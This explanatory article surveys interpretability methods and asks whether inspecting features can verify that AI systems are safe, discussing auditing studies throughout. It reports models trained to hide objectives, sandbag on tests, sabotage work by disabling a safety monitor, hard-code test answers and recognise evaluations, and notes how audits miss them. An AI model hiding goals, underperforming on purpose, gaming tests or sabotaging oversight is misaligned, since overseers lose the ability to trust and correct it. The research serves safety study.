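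A detailed earlier study of this task had already identified the five heads with the highest consistency for the right name. They include both "name mover" heads, which raise the right name's score, and "negative name mover" heads, which lower it. The consistency rate is high for both kinds, so it can be used to locate the information but not to tell whether a head helps or hinders the answer.

Luo and colleagues also compared their method, InverseScope, with sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, using a benchmark of facts about entities, such as the language spoken in a city. InverseScope identified the right attribute more often at every layer. The original benchmark tests whether interventions change the model's behaviour, but the researchers tested only whether each method could identify the attribute, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

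Their most informative experiment combined sampling with an intervention. When a prompt gives a few examples of translation and then a new word, copying a representation from certain middle layers into another run of the model makes it perform the same task on a different word. This works only within a narrow range of layers, and nobody had explained why. In Gemma-2-2B, the outputs of the attention layers began to encode the task consistently around layer 13 but the new word only from about layer 16. Between those layers, a representation carries the task without a particular word, which would explain why it transfers. The transplant provides the evidence that the model uses the information, and the samples help explain why the transplant works only in those layers.

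The 2025 version of *InverseScope* works reliably only on prompts of a few dozen tokens, and people still have to come up with the hypotheses. The version listed for the ICML 2026 conference handles models of up to 14 billion parameters and prompts unlike those used in training, according to its abstract. Both versions treat nearby representations as equivalent for the rest of the network, but later layers may greatly amplify a small difference in one direction and ignore a large one in another.

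### Tracing a representation back to the words of the prompt

Shu's source-grounded inversion uses neither sampling nor text generation. For GPT-2 small, it starts from an attention layer's output at the last token and works backward through the model's computation on the prompt. It produces a list of numbers for each prompt token, in the same form as the token's embedding. People can't read these lists as words, but the magnitude of the numbers at each position indicates which tokens the layer's output drew on.

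Shu tested this on prompts containing a cue, a context word that bears on the last word, as "river" does before "bank". At layer 6, the inverse put more of its weight on the cue than on random positions, by 0.190 (95% interval 0.096 to 0.297). Shu calls layer 6 an exploratory peak, and the interval doesn't account for how that layer was chosen. Picking the best layer after seeing the results tends to exaggerate an effect. If the true effect were 0.10 at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and each measurement had an independent random error of about 0.05, the largest of the 12 would average about 0.18. A fair estimate would require fixing the layer in advance and using new prompts.

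A second test was about grammatical agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet", the verb has to agree with "keys", not the distracting noun "cabinet". Shu's corrections improved the preference for the right noun by 0.046 over ordinary backpropagation (interval 0.027 to 0.066), again at the chosen layer. In the abstract, Shu reports a gain over backpropagation for this test but not for the cue test. So a single backward pass, without any calibration, may provide some of what the method shows.

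As with images, the method uses the source input's path through the model, so it can't show what the representation alone retains. It is closer to attribution over the words of the prompt, since it can point to a word such as "river" but can't produce a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt.

### Training a model to describe representations

Decoders that write descriptions are designed to capture such concepts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's representations. Each oracle is a copy of the model it inspects, fine-tuned on about a million examples, and takes representations as input alongside a question in plain English. A researcher can ask what language a text is in or whether the model treats a conversation as a test. Training takes 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters, and the oracle can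 be used on later fine-tuned versions of the model without further training.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, took a different approach at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the inspected model. The verbaliser receives a representation $h$ and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to rebuild the representation. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of

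$$\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|^2,$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstruction. The researchers report the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstruction is always the average representation and 1 if it is perfect. It reached between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, the remaining squared error is 30% of what guessing the average would give.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. Some early runs without a preparatory stage produced garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned both copies on text summaries written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. They tested the final system for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their parts. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

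The third approach trains no decoder at all. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens. For a layer $\ell$, it averages the rates at which the model's final representations change with the representation at that layer,

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

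over token positions $t$, the same or later positions $t'$, and 1,000 prompts. Multiplying a representation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The top tokens are the words that this representation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

This lens and Shu's method both use derivatives. Shu's method takes them at the input being explained, while the lens averages them over many prompts. The averaging keeps the content of the current prompt from entering through the derivatives, but it also hides effects that vary with context. If raising some number makes "yes" more likely in one prompt and less likely by the same amount in another, the average is zero, though the number may have determined both answers. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly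 the first third of the layers.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens returned "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Separate interventions test whether the model uses such content. In one, they suppressed the part of the representation that the lens can read, and the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

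### Where a description gets its content

An image decoder can fill gaps with details from its training data, such as the usual red of a stop sign, and a text decoder can do the same with facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the verbaliser for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller model check its claims. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

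Longer training didn't reduce the rate of false claims. This makes sense if the name of the wrong chronicle still points the reconstructor towards Korean history. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced the false claims with several extensions, including ones that draw on several layers and positions. Scores on all their evaluations improved early in training, but some got worse as it continued, so a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better description.

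An oracle can take its answer from the question instead of the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that simply rewording the question shifted scores by up to ten points in either direction. One oracle, asked about a model's answer to a query on bypassing electronic locks, made up an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) controls for one form of this problem by asking an oracle whether a model believed it was "in evaluation or in deployment", then swapping the two options and averaging the results, since an oracle may favour whichever option comes last. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) removes the cue by using a decoder that receives no question.

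*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that the confidence these decoders stated in writing carried almost no information about whether their answers were right, at least in the setting it tested. It also cites an earlier evaluation on safety tasks, in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

Natural language autoencoders aren't asked about a particular topic, but the summaries used as their first training examples act as a prior. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write these summaries by describing what a language model reading the text must be "thinking about". The verbaliser therefore learned its style, and perhaps some of its content, from one model's guesses about another's inner workings. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully. A description may sound like someone's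 train of thought partly because the first training examples did.

The injectivity result means that a representation determines the prompt in principle, so a capable decoder could recover much of the prompt and make its own inferences from it. If a description of the rejected job application mentions that the applicant has changed jobs often, the inspected model may have inferred this, or the decoder may have inferred it from the recovered dates. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that their verbaliser could make inferences that the representation doesn't encode. They expect this to be limited because the verbaliser receives one representation and not the whole text, but call this speculation.

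A useful control separates two steps that the decoder may be combining. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) trained models to recover the input text from a language model's representations, then had the recovered text interpreted. If this does as well as describing the representations directly, the description contains nothing that a reader of the prompt couldn't have supplied. The model might still have the concept, but the description would no longer be evidence that it does.

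The same ambiguity affects claims about what a model believes. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues looked at whether Claude Opus 4.6 registers that it is being tested even when it doesn't mention this. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of them referred to a test. Flags were more common on tests than in ordinary use, where the rate was 4% for a set of programming sessions. Pushing the model's representations towards a "being tested" direction made flags more common, and rewriting the prompts to look more realistic generally made them less common.

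*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that none of these checks establishes that the model believes it is being tested. A representation that encoded only the prompt's artificial style, or a benchmark's formatting, would respond in the same way to all three changes. The checks show only that the descriptions track something that differs between tests and ordinary use. One could separate these possibilities by using artificial-looking prompts from real users and realistic-looking tests, and seeing whether the descriptions follow the prompt's appearance or its actual source.

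### Editing the description

Because the reconstructor turns text into representations, researchers can edit a description and try out the result in the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it usually completed with a rhyme on "rabbit". At the end of the line, before the model had written the second one, the description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout, along with related words, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. Then they added the difference, at a chosen strength $\alpha$, to the original representation:

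$$h+\alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|},\qquad \Delta=\mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}})-\mathrm{AR}(z).$$

With strong enough steering, the "rabbit" endings disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes. The steering worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd. Replacing the representation outright with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6.

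This experiment alone is modest evidence that the model had planned the rhyme, since adding a "mouse" direction might make "mouse" more likely whatever the model had planned. A second experiment reduces this worry. The prompt asked for a random odd number, but the system instructions indicated that even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steering the model to match made odd answers more common, while a random push of the same kind increased them less. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat, so it seems to have changed something the answer depends on. However, the researchers describe the behaviour as brittle and couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

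These edits are the closest text inversion comes to testing dependence, and the evidence is the change in the output rather than the description.

### What words can show, and what they can hide

Text can describe abstract properties that a picture can't show. An inverse image might contain snow, but it can't express "even numbers are rewarded" or "halfway through the task", and many of the properties people want to know about in a language model are of this kind. A description also needs less interpretation than a picture, in which one viewer may see fur and another a wolf. Because a description makes explicit claims, people can count how many are false, which is difficult with a blurred image.

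The same explicitness makes mistakes more persuasive. A picture of a wolf in the snow leaves the viewer to infer that the snow mattered, whereas a decoder that produces text can write that the model chose its answer for a particular reason. Readers are used to trusting such sentences as if they came from someone who knows. The decoder can easily write a causal explanation, and the objective of rebuilding a representation doesn't check whether that explanation is true.

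Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to deal with this when Opus 4.6 solved an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the descriptions at that point referred to deception. Someone who read only those descriptions might conclude that the model had planned to deceive the user. But the references appeared only at the token with the answer, not before it, and the researchers took them as a sign that the model had registered the mismatch. A separate analysis of which features contributed to the answer indicated that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool and relied on that value more than on the tool's result.

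Omissions from a description are even harder to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a representation contains a concept from whether an oracle can put it into words, and reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a similar concern that a model with a planted backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour, may be unable to put the trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. If a description never mentions deception, there may be none in the model, or the decoder may be unable to express it.

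## Can inspecting features verify that a system is safe?

If nobody sees anything alarming in a set of feature images, that result is as hard to interpret as a text description that never mentions deception. Safety verification depends on negative results like these because it has to rule out a harm across a range of inputs.

### One example or every case

One photograph can prove that the wolf classifier has a fault. If the classifier labels a husky in the snow "wolf", the developer can rerun the photograph and start on a repair. The error is real even if a misleading feature image led the developer to the photograph.

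Showing that the classifier never makes this mistake is harder, because the claim covers every photograph of a husky in the snow that it might be given, including those nobody has taken yet. A tool that misses half of all faults is still useful for finding them, but if it finds none, that is only weak evidence that there are none.

### What a clean sample of features is worth

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has produced a dictionary of a million features for some network. An inspector draws 3,000 of them at random, studies the images for each, and judges them all harmless. If a share $p$ of the dictionary is harmful and the inspector recognises every harmful feature they see, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on $p$:

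$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001.$$

The harmful share could therefore be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 features in a dictionary of a million. If there were more than 1,000, a sample with this few harmful features would turn up less than one time in 20. The actual number may be lower.

An inspector who recognises only half of the harmful features would find one with probability $p/2$ at each draw, so the bound doubles to 2,000 features. Even half may be optimistic, because when Zimmermann and colleagues tested people on photographs slightly less extreme than a unit's strongest ones, the scores of people using optimised images fell almost to chance.

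Inspecting ten times as many features lowers the first bound to about 100. To be 95% confident that no feature is harmful, the inspector would have to study 950,000 of the million, since a single harmful feature has a 5% chance of being among the remaining 50,000. If the inspector recognises a harmful feature only half the time, studying the whole dictionary once still leaves a 50% chance of missing it.

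These bounds hold only if the features are drawn at random. Features whose labels mention weapons or lying are a better place to look for faults, but finding none there doesn't limit how many of the dictionary's other features could be faulty.

If a classifier makes no errors when tested on 3,000 random photographs, its error rate on photographs of that kind is probably below 0.1%. Testing measures errors directly, so inspecting features is worthwhile only if it can reveal something that testing would miss. The best candidate is a rare trigger, such as a smiley face that causes errors but appears in none of the test photographs. An inspector might find a feature for smiley faces, though the dictionary of features is less likely to include one if the photographs used to build it also had no smiley faces.

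The count also assumes that the harm lies in single features. Casper and colleagues trained a network to mislabel wallets when a green star is present. Its features for wallets and for green stars would each look harmless, because the fault lies in how later layers combine them. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, and a sample of 3,000 features contains 4.5 million of them, fewer than one in 100,000.

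The dictionary is also incomplete. Anything the autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no entry, so an inspector cannot visualize it. The bound of 1,000 features therefore applies only to the dictionary and cannot by itself support a safety claim about the whole network.

### Passing feature rules to a solver

A proof can cover every case, which no sample can do. The most developed attempt to base proofs on features comes from researchers at NASA contractors, Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing. In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Lungeanu and colleagues (2023) worked with TaxiNet, a network that uses a camera image to estimate an aircraft's angle to the runway's centre line and the distance of its nose from that line. They labelled 450 images by hand for features such as the centre line, shadows and skid marks, then trained decision trees to predict each label from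 the activations of neurons near the end of the network.

Each path through a tree gives a rule, for example that a centre line is present if one neuron is above 0.4 and another is below 2.1. The researchers kept only rules that were right for every training image they applied to. An engineer can use such a rule to restate a requirement in terms of neurons. "If the centre line is visible, the estimate must stay within these limits" becomes "if these neurons are in these ranges, the estimate must stay within these limits". A program called a solver can then search for an input that breaks the restated requirement, and can sometimes prove that none exists.

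The 2023 paper left this last step to future work. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that carries it out for rules about a network's output. In their main example, the network classifies handwritten digits. The tool finds the rule for the label "5" that covers the most training images, and records the lowest and highest value that each pixel and each neuron takes across those images. These ranges form two boxes, $B_x$ for the pixels and $B_h$ for the neurons. For each of the other nine digits, the solver looks for an input inside both boxes that scores higher for that digit than for "5". If it can show that there are none, it has proved that

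$$x\in B_x\ \text{ and }\ H(x)\in B_h\quad\Rightarrow\quad F_5(H(x))>F_c(H(x))\ \text{ for every other digit } c.$$

The solver proved this in 15 seconds for a rule that covers 4,332 training images. The guarantee holds for every image in the boxes, including untested ones, so it is far stronger than a test that finds no failures in any number of samples.

The example is less impressive because its rule is about a layer of ten neurons, which are probably the network's scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the neuron for "5" to be above 2,202.6 and the neurons for eight of the other nine digits to be below 1,778.3 or some lower limit. If these are the final scores, the rule already implies that "5" beats those eight digits. A rule about the previous layer, which has 32 neurons, would be closer to a statement about features. The researchers tried one for the digit 2 that covers 917 training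 images. The solver ruled out six of the nine alternatives and ran out of time on the other three, taking 20 minutes in total.

When a proof fails, the tool tries again with a smaller region. It first fixes the neurons to their values for a single image, then the pixels as well. The last attempt is certain to succeed, but it covers only that one image, and running the network on the image would give the same answer. A successful proof therefore means little unless we know how large a region it covers.

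Even a proof over a large region only connects the neurons to the output, while the requirement is about the centre line. Applying the proof to the requirement assumes that the neurons are in the stated ranges whenever a centre line is visible. The solver can't check this assumption because no formula over pixels defines a centre line. It can only be tested on labelled photographs, which brings back the sampling problem.

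*Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis and colleagues, 2025), a replication with the same title as the 2023 paper, tested the method's rules on handwritten digits and images of lymphoma tissue. When a rule applied to a new image, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the best rule for each feature covered on average only 60% of the digit images that had the feature, and 46% of the lymphoma images. For the networks in the original study, the figures were 62% for TaxiNet and 32% for an object detector for driving. The proof does not cover images that show the feature but fall outside the rule. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (Formica, Zanenga and colleagues, 2026) combined the ten best rules for each feature, which raised coverage by about 26 percentage points for digits and 31 for lymphoma, with almost no loss of precision.

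The rules can also be wrong about what is in the picture. For the driving network, the rule for "no pedestrian" was right in 77% of the validation images it applied to. Even if an engineer proved that the car's software behaves correctly whenever the neurons satisfy this rule, a pedestrian would still have been present in the other 23% of those images.

A more modest use of the rules is to monitor the system, so that it acts only on images inside the proven region and passes the others to a person. Low coverage then means more work for people instead of less safety, but the rules must still be right about the images the monitor accepts. Gopinath and colleagues proposed a similar monitor for TaxiNet that would reject images satisfying the rule for a missing centre line.

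Proof is easier to use when a requirement is already stated in numbers. The inputs to ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, are quantities such as distance and speed, so engineers can write the requirement exactly, without labelled photographs. But large networks are still hard to check. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, studied how hard it is to check whether a set of rules holds for a network, whether the rules contradict one another, and whether together they determine the output for every input. Most versions of these problems are co-NP-complete. A counterexample to a rule is quick to check once found, but no known method can always rule one out without explosive growth in computation as networks get larger.

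### Blind audits of language models

Nobody has a formal definition of deception that a solver could check in a language model. Researchers therefore measure how well inspectors find planted faults, much as Casper and colleagues did with image classifiers. One team trains a model to have a hidden fault, and a second team, which doesn't know what the fault is, tries to find it.

In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran such an exercise with a model that had a hidden objective and had learned to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective. People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers gave the same problem to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability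 tools found the objective in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers say the interpretability tools and the training data search were both key to success, though they developed and tested the agents on the same problem.

These rates are useful for finding faults but weak support for a claim of safety. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that the agent never raises a false alarm. If a single agent with a 13% detection rate finds nothing, the chance falls only to

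$$\frac{0.5\times 0.87}{0.5\times 0.87+0.5}\approx 47\%.$$

With the pooled agents, it falls to 37%.

*AuditBench* tests how far such results generalise. It contains 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on example conversations or on documents that describe the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

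| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the opening words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
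| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools get the model to produce text and don't need access to its activations. Tools that use activations helped on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those targets, the success rate averaged 46.9% across five such tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, these tools made the agent slightly worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model.

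One behaviour, a sceptical attitude to the regulation of AI, was an exception. On an easy target, the agent found it in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's features pointed to AI governance, and the agent then questioned the model about policy until the bias showed. Advocates hope features will be used this way, but the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the same target when it had helper models that wrote texts or opening words.

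In another case, the agent failed even though the features pointed to the right area. The model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers, and the autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A visible feature isn't enough if the person or agent looking at it can't work out what to test next.

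Each run allowed ten guesses, so a successful agent could have made nine wrong ones. That is reasonable for a search, since a person can check ten guesses, but an agent that always makes ten guesses can't show that a model is clean. The planted behaviours may also be weaker than their descriptions suggest. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models with prompts designed to trigger the documented behaviour. Seven showed it in more than half of their responses and clearly more often than an untrained model. The comparison model suggests that these 13 were the benchmark's smaller versions, not the 70-billion-parameter ones in the table. The result is still a reason to check that a fault exists before blaming a tool for missing it.

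Some audits include harmless models, which makes it possible to count false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team led by the UK AI Security Institute looked for models that deliberately underperform on tests. The auditors classified only one of five models correctly, and two of five after they were also allowed to train the models. Detectors based on the models' activations flagged one underperforming model but also raised false alarms on harmless ones. The researchers claim no quantitative guarantees because they had only ten models and one team of auditors.

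Anthropic's test of its own pre-release audit went better. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which model was which studied the results and classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary identified only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost among thousands of conversations.

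That evidence consisted of what the models wrote and did, such as disabling a safety monitor they had been asked to repair. The researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide, and they describe this as the main limitation. The sample is also small. The audit caught all three saboteurs, but a method that catches only 37% of such saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time.

### Faults that nobody planted

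A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this with ordinary conversations. In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain a short program. The function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 attempts after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".

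Their pipeline turned thousands of such experiments into claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change a certain behaviour. They counted a claim as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder on the model's activations.

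None of the three tools improved the predictor's predictions on either target model. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an AI agent spent a night optimising the prompts and settings. The tools influenced the predictions, but they misled the predictor about as often as they helped. They usually showed both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that mattered, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output included an explicit cause for only 0.6% of the claims whose edit changed the behaviour.

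Karvonen and colleagues offer an explanation for the contrast with the audits. Narrow training on a planted behaviour leaves unusual content in the activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't belong. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often something ordinary in the prompt, such as a parameter's name, which is hard to pick out among the many other ordinary concepts in the activations. An inspector looking for a suspicious feature in the wolf classifier would have the same problem with snow, because snow is an ordinary thing to find in a photograph.

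The experiment has limits. The tools could only read activations, because a predictor that could change them could have run something close to the experiment it was meant to predict. Nobody knows how high a perfect tool could score. In every case, someone could also learn the answer by editing the prompt, but interpretability is most valuable where no such edit exists. The researchers treat the result mainly as a bad sign for those harder cases.

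### What laboratories do with internal evidence

Tests of what a model can do matter most for decisions about releasing it. Taylor and colleagues describe evaluations of dangerous capabilities as core to assessing a model's risk, and cite safety plans from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that depend on them. Their work on underperformance shows why relying on these tests is risky, since a model that hides its abilities could pass them and go into use with too few safeguards.

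Anthropic also audits its models for harmful tendencies before release. Treutlein and colleagues say that the company's pilot report on sabotage risk cites these audits as evidence that current Claude models are unlikely to sabotage the company. The auditing method they tested relied on conversations with the models and didn't include feature inspection. Interpretability does play some part in Anthropic's audits, though. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* mentions that the company has also used its tool-equipped investigator on real models, and that the investigator found notable behaviours.

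Karvonen and colleagues describe how interpretability evidence appears in the system cards, the safety documents Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic used interpretability tools on questions that nobody could answer another way, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it, or was reasoning about whoever would grade it. Most of the examples come with a caution about how far to trust the tools. This seems appropriate, since there was nothing to check the answers against, but it also means that the least certain part of the assessment depends on these tools.

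### Assurance, layers and debugging

Some researchers hope that interpretability will eventually be enough to show that a system is safe. Leo Gao defends a long-term effort to find circuits that are both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, because he thinks deeper understanding will still apply as models change. A good argument for this is that a capable model may behave differently when it detects a test, in which case no amount of testing could verify that it is safe. The reply is that a circuit sufficient for a harmful behaviour shows one way the behaviour can arise, and verifying safety requires ruling out all the others. The proofs available so far cover small regions of small networks, and even those need someone to work out what the neurons represent in the world.

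Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 for treating interpretability as one layer of protection among several. He would judge its methods by how well they work on real models, even if they give only partial understanding. The value of a layer depends on whether it catches faults that the others miss. Suppose testing misses 20% of faults and feature inspection misses 50%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 10%. If inspection finds only faults that testing also finds, together they still miss 20%.

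The audits give mixed evidence about this. In the case where a sparse autoencoder helped most, simpler tools did better on the same model, which suggests that the methods overlap. But on the underperforming models, detectors inside the network picked up a signal that conversations and transcripts hadn't revealed, though they also raised false alarms. An extra check can also do harm if it takes attention away from the others. In *AuditBench*, steering the models towards honesty made them claim faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

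A third, more modest position treats interpretability as a form of debugging. A developer finds the mechanism behind a fault, changes it, and verifies that the change removes the fault and breaks nothing else within a fixed range of inputs. For the wolf classifier, the range might be 10,000 photographs with every possible change in brightness of up to 5%. The developer could suppress the feature for snow and use a solver to search this range for any picture of a husky that the classifier still labels a wolf. The claim is narrow enough to be proved for some networks, and a failed proof may produce a picture that the classifier still mislabels.

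The objection is that people have to be able to write down the range, and the range they can write down usually isn't the one they care about. Nobody can write down the range of all photographs of huskies, and for a language model, "harmful" is no easier to define than "husky". A photograph taken from a new angle falls outside the 10,000 photographs and their brightened copies, so the developer also has to decide what the classifier should do with such photographs and find a reliable way to recognise them.

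## What must a visualisation method show before its images count as evidence?

No solver can check a picture of a feature, so confidence in such pictures has to come from testing the method that makes them. These tests are only useful if some result would count as failure.

Heatmaps can look smooth and plausible yet rank pixels little better than a random order would, or worse. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four networks to classify defects on silicon wafers. For three of them they used Grad-CAM, a popular method that shades the regions where a late layer's activations do most to raise the label's score. One network's maps highlighted almost the same patch in the upper-left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. The researchers then blanked out pixels in the order the maps ranked them and averaged the label's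 probability along the way. A good map makes the probability collapse early, so a lower score is better. This network's maps scored 0.486, against 0.498 for a random order. Another network's maps did worse than random, scoring 0.544 against 0.508.

Inverse images can also look convincing for reasons unrelated to the network. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations by how close they come to real use. In the closest, the intended users do their job with the explanation. A cheaper kind gives ordinary people a simplified task, and the cheapest involves no people and computes a score that stands in for usefulness. Running the cheap tests first makes sense because a method that fails them may not be worth the expense of the others.

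### Testing the picture

One test of a visualisation method is to replace the network's trained weights with random ones, refit whatever the method fits, and make the picture again. The method fails if a viewer would draw the same conclusion from the new picture. Adebayo and colleagues used this test on saliency maps. A picture made by feature inversion may be accurate even if the method fails, because an untrained network can retain enough information about a photo of a wolf to reconstruct it clearly. But a failure means the picture can't be used as evidence of something the network learned.

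A visualisation method must show that its images depend on the selected feature and the representation being inverted. The first test keeps the photograph and selects a different feature, and the method fails if the picture doesn't change. The second keeps the representation but takes anything else the method uses from another photograph, and the method fails if the picture follows that photograph. Shu ran both tests on GPT-2, using text. Selecting a different token changed the result almost completely (cosine similarity 0.079). But when the representation came from one text and the path through the network from another, the result was closer to the inverse for the text that supplied the path (0.496) than to the inverse for the text that supplied the representation (0.189).

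A visualisation method must show that the content of its images comes from the network's representation. This can be tested by refitting the decoder on different photographs, changing the prior, or feeding in something the training data would not predict, such as a blue apple. The method fails if the picture follows the prior or the training data where it should follow the representation. Missing content needs the same check. When Shu calibrated source-grounded inversion for a Vision Transformer on 512 photographs, the inverse images had a similarity of 0.129 to their originals. The similarity rose to 0.702 with 4,096 photographs and 0.724 with 8,192. The network was the same each time, so someone who saw only the first set of pictures might blame it for losses that came from the calibration.

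*Repeated runs.* A method fails this test if the part of the picture that the viewer relies on changes when the method is run from another random start or refit on another sample of the same kind. Source-grounded inversion does well here. Across three separate calibration samples, the average similarity to the photograph had a standard deviation below 0.005 on each of three networks. On GPT-2, inverses from two calibrations had a cosine similarity of 0.912.

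A method's images must agree between runs, but agreement is not enough, because a method that always shades the same corner would also produce it. In the wafer audit, the network whose maps were worst at finding important pixels had some of the most stable maps, with an average similarity of 0.891 when the researchers shifted the input, rotated it or added noise.

### Testing it against the network's behaviour

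A visualisation method should show that the network processes its images normally. One test is to feed an image back into the network and compare its activations with those for ordinary photographs. An inverse image fails if it does not at least bring back something close to the representation it depicts. Shu's inverse images for ResNet18 looked almost identical to the photographs (0.938), but the representations they produced had a cosine of only 0.65 with the originals, and the Vision Transformer's had 0.25. Search had reached a cosine of 0.958 on ResNet18 with pictures that looked nothing like the photographs.

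Shu doesn't count a low figure as an error, and the pictures kept enough of the representation to distinguish the right photograph from a random one nearly every time. Most viewers would still assume a stronger result, that the network would treat the picture as it treated the photograph. Geirhos and colleagues stress that passing such a check doesn't make a method trustworthy, because other tests might find problems.

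To test a visualisation method, researchers can show one group of people its images of a feature and another group real photographs that excite the feature, then ask both to predict how the feature will respond to new inputs. The method fails if the first group does no better than the second. The new inputs should cover the feature's whole range of responses, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that scores dropped sharply when the questions moved away from the extremes.

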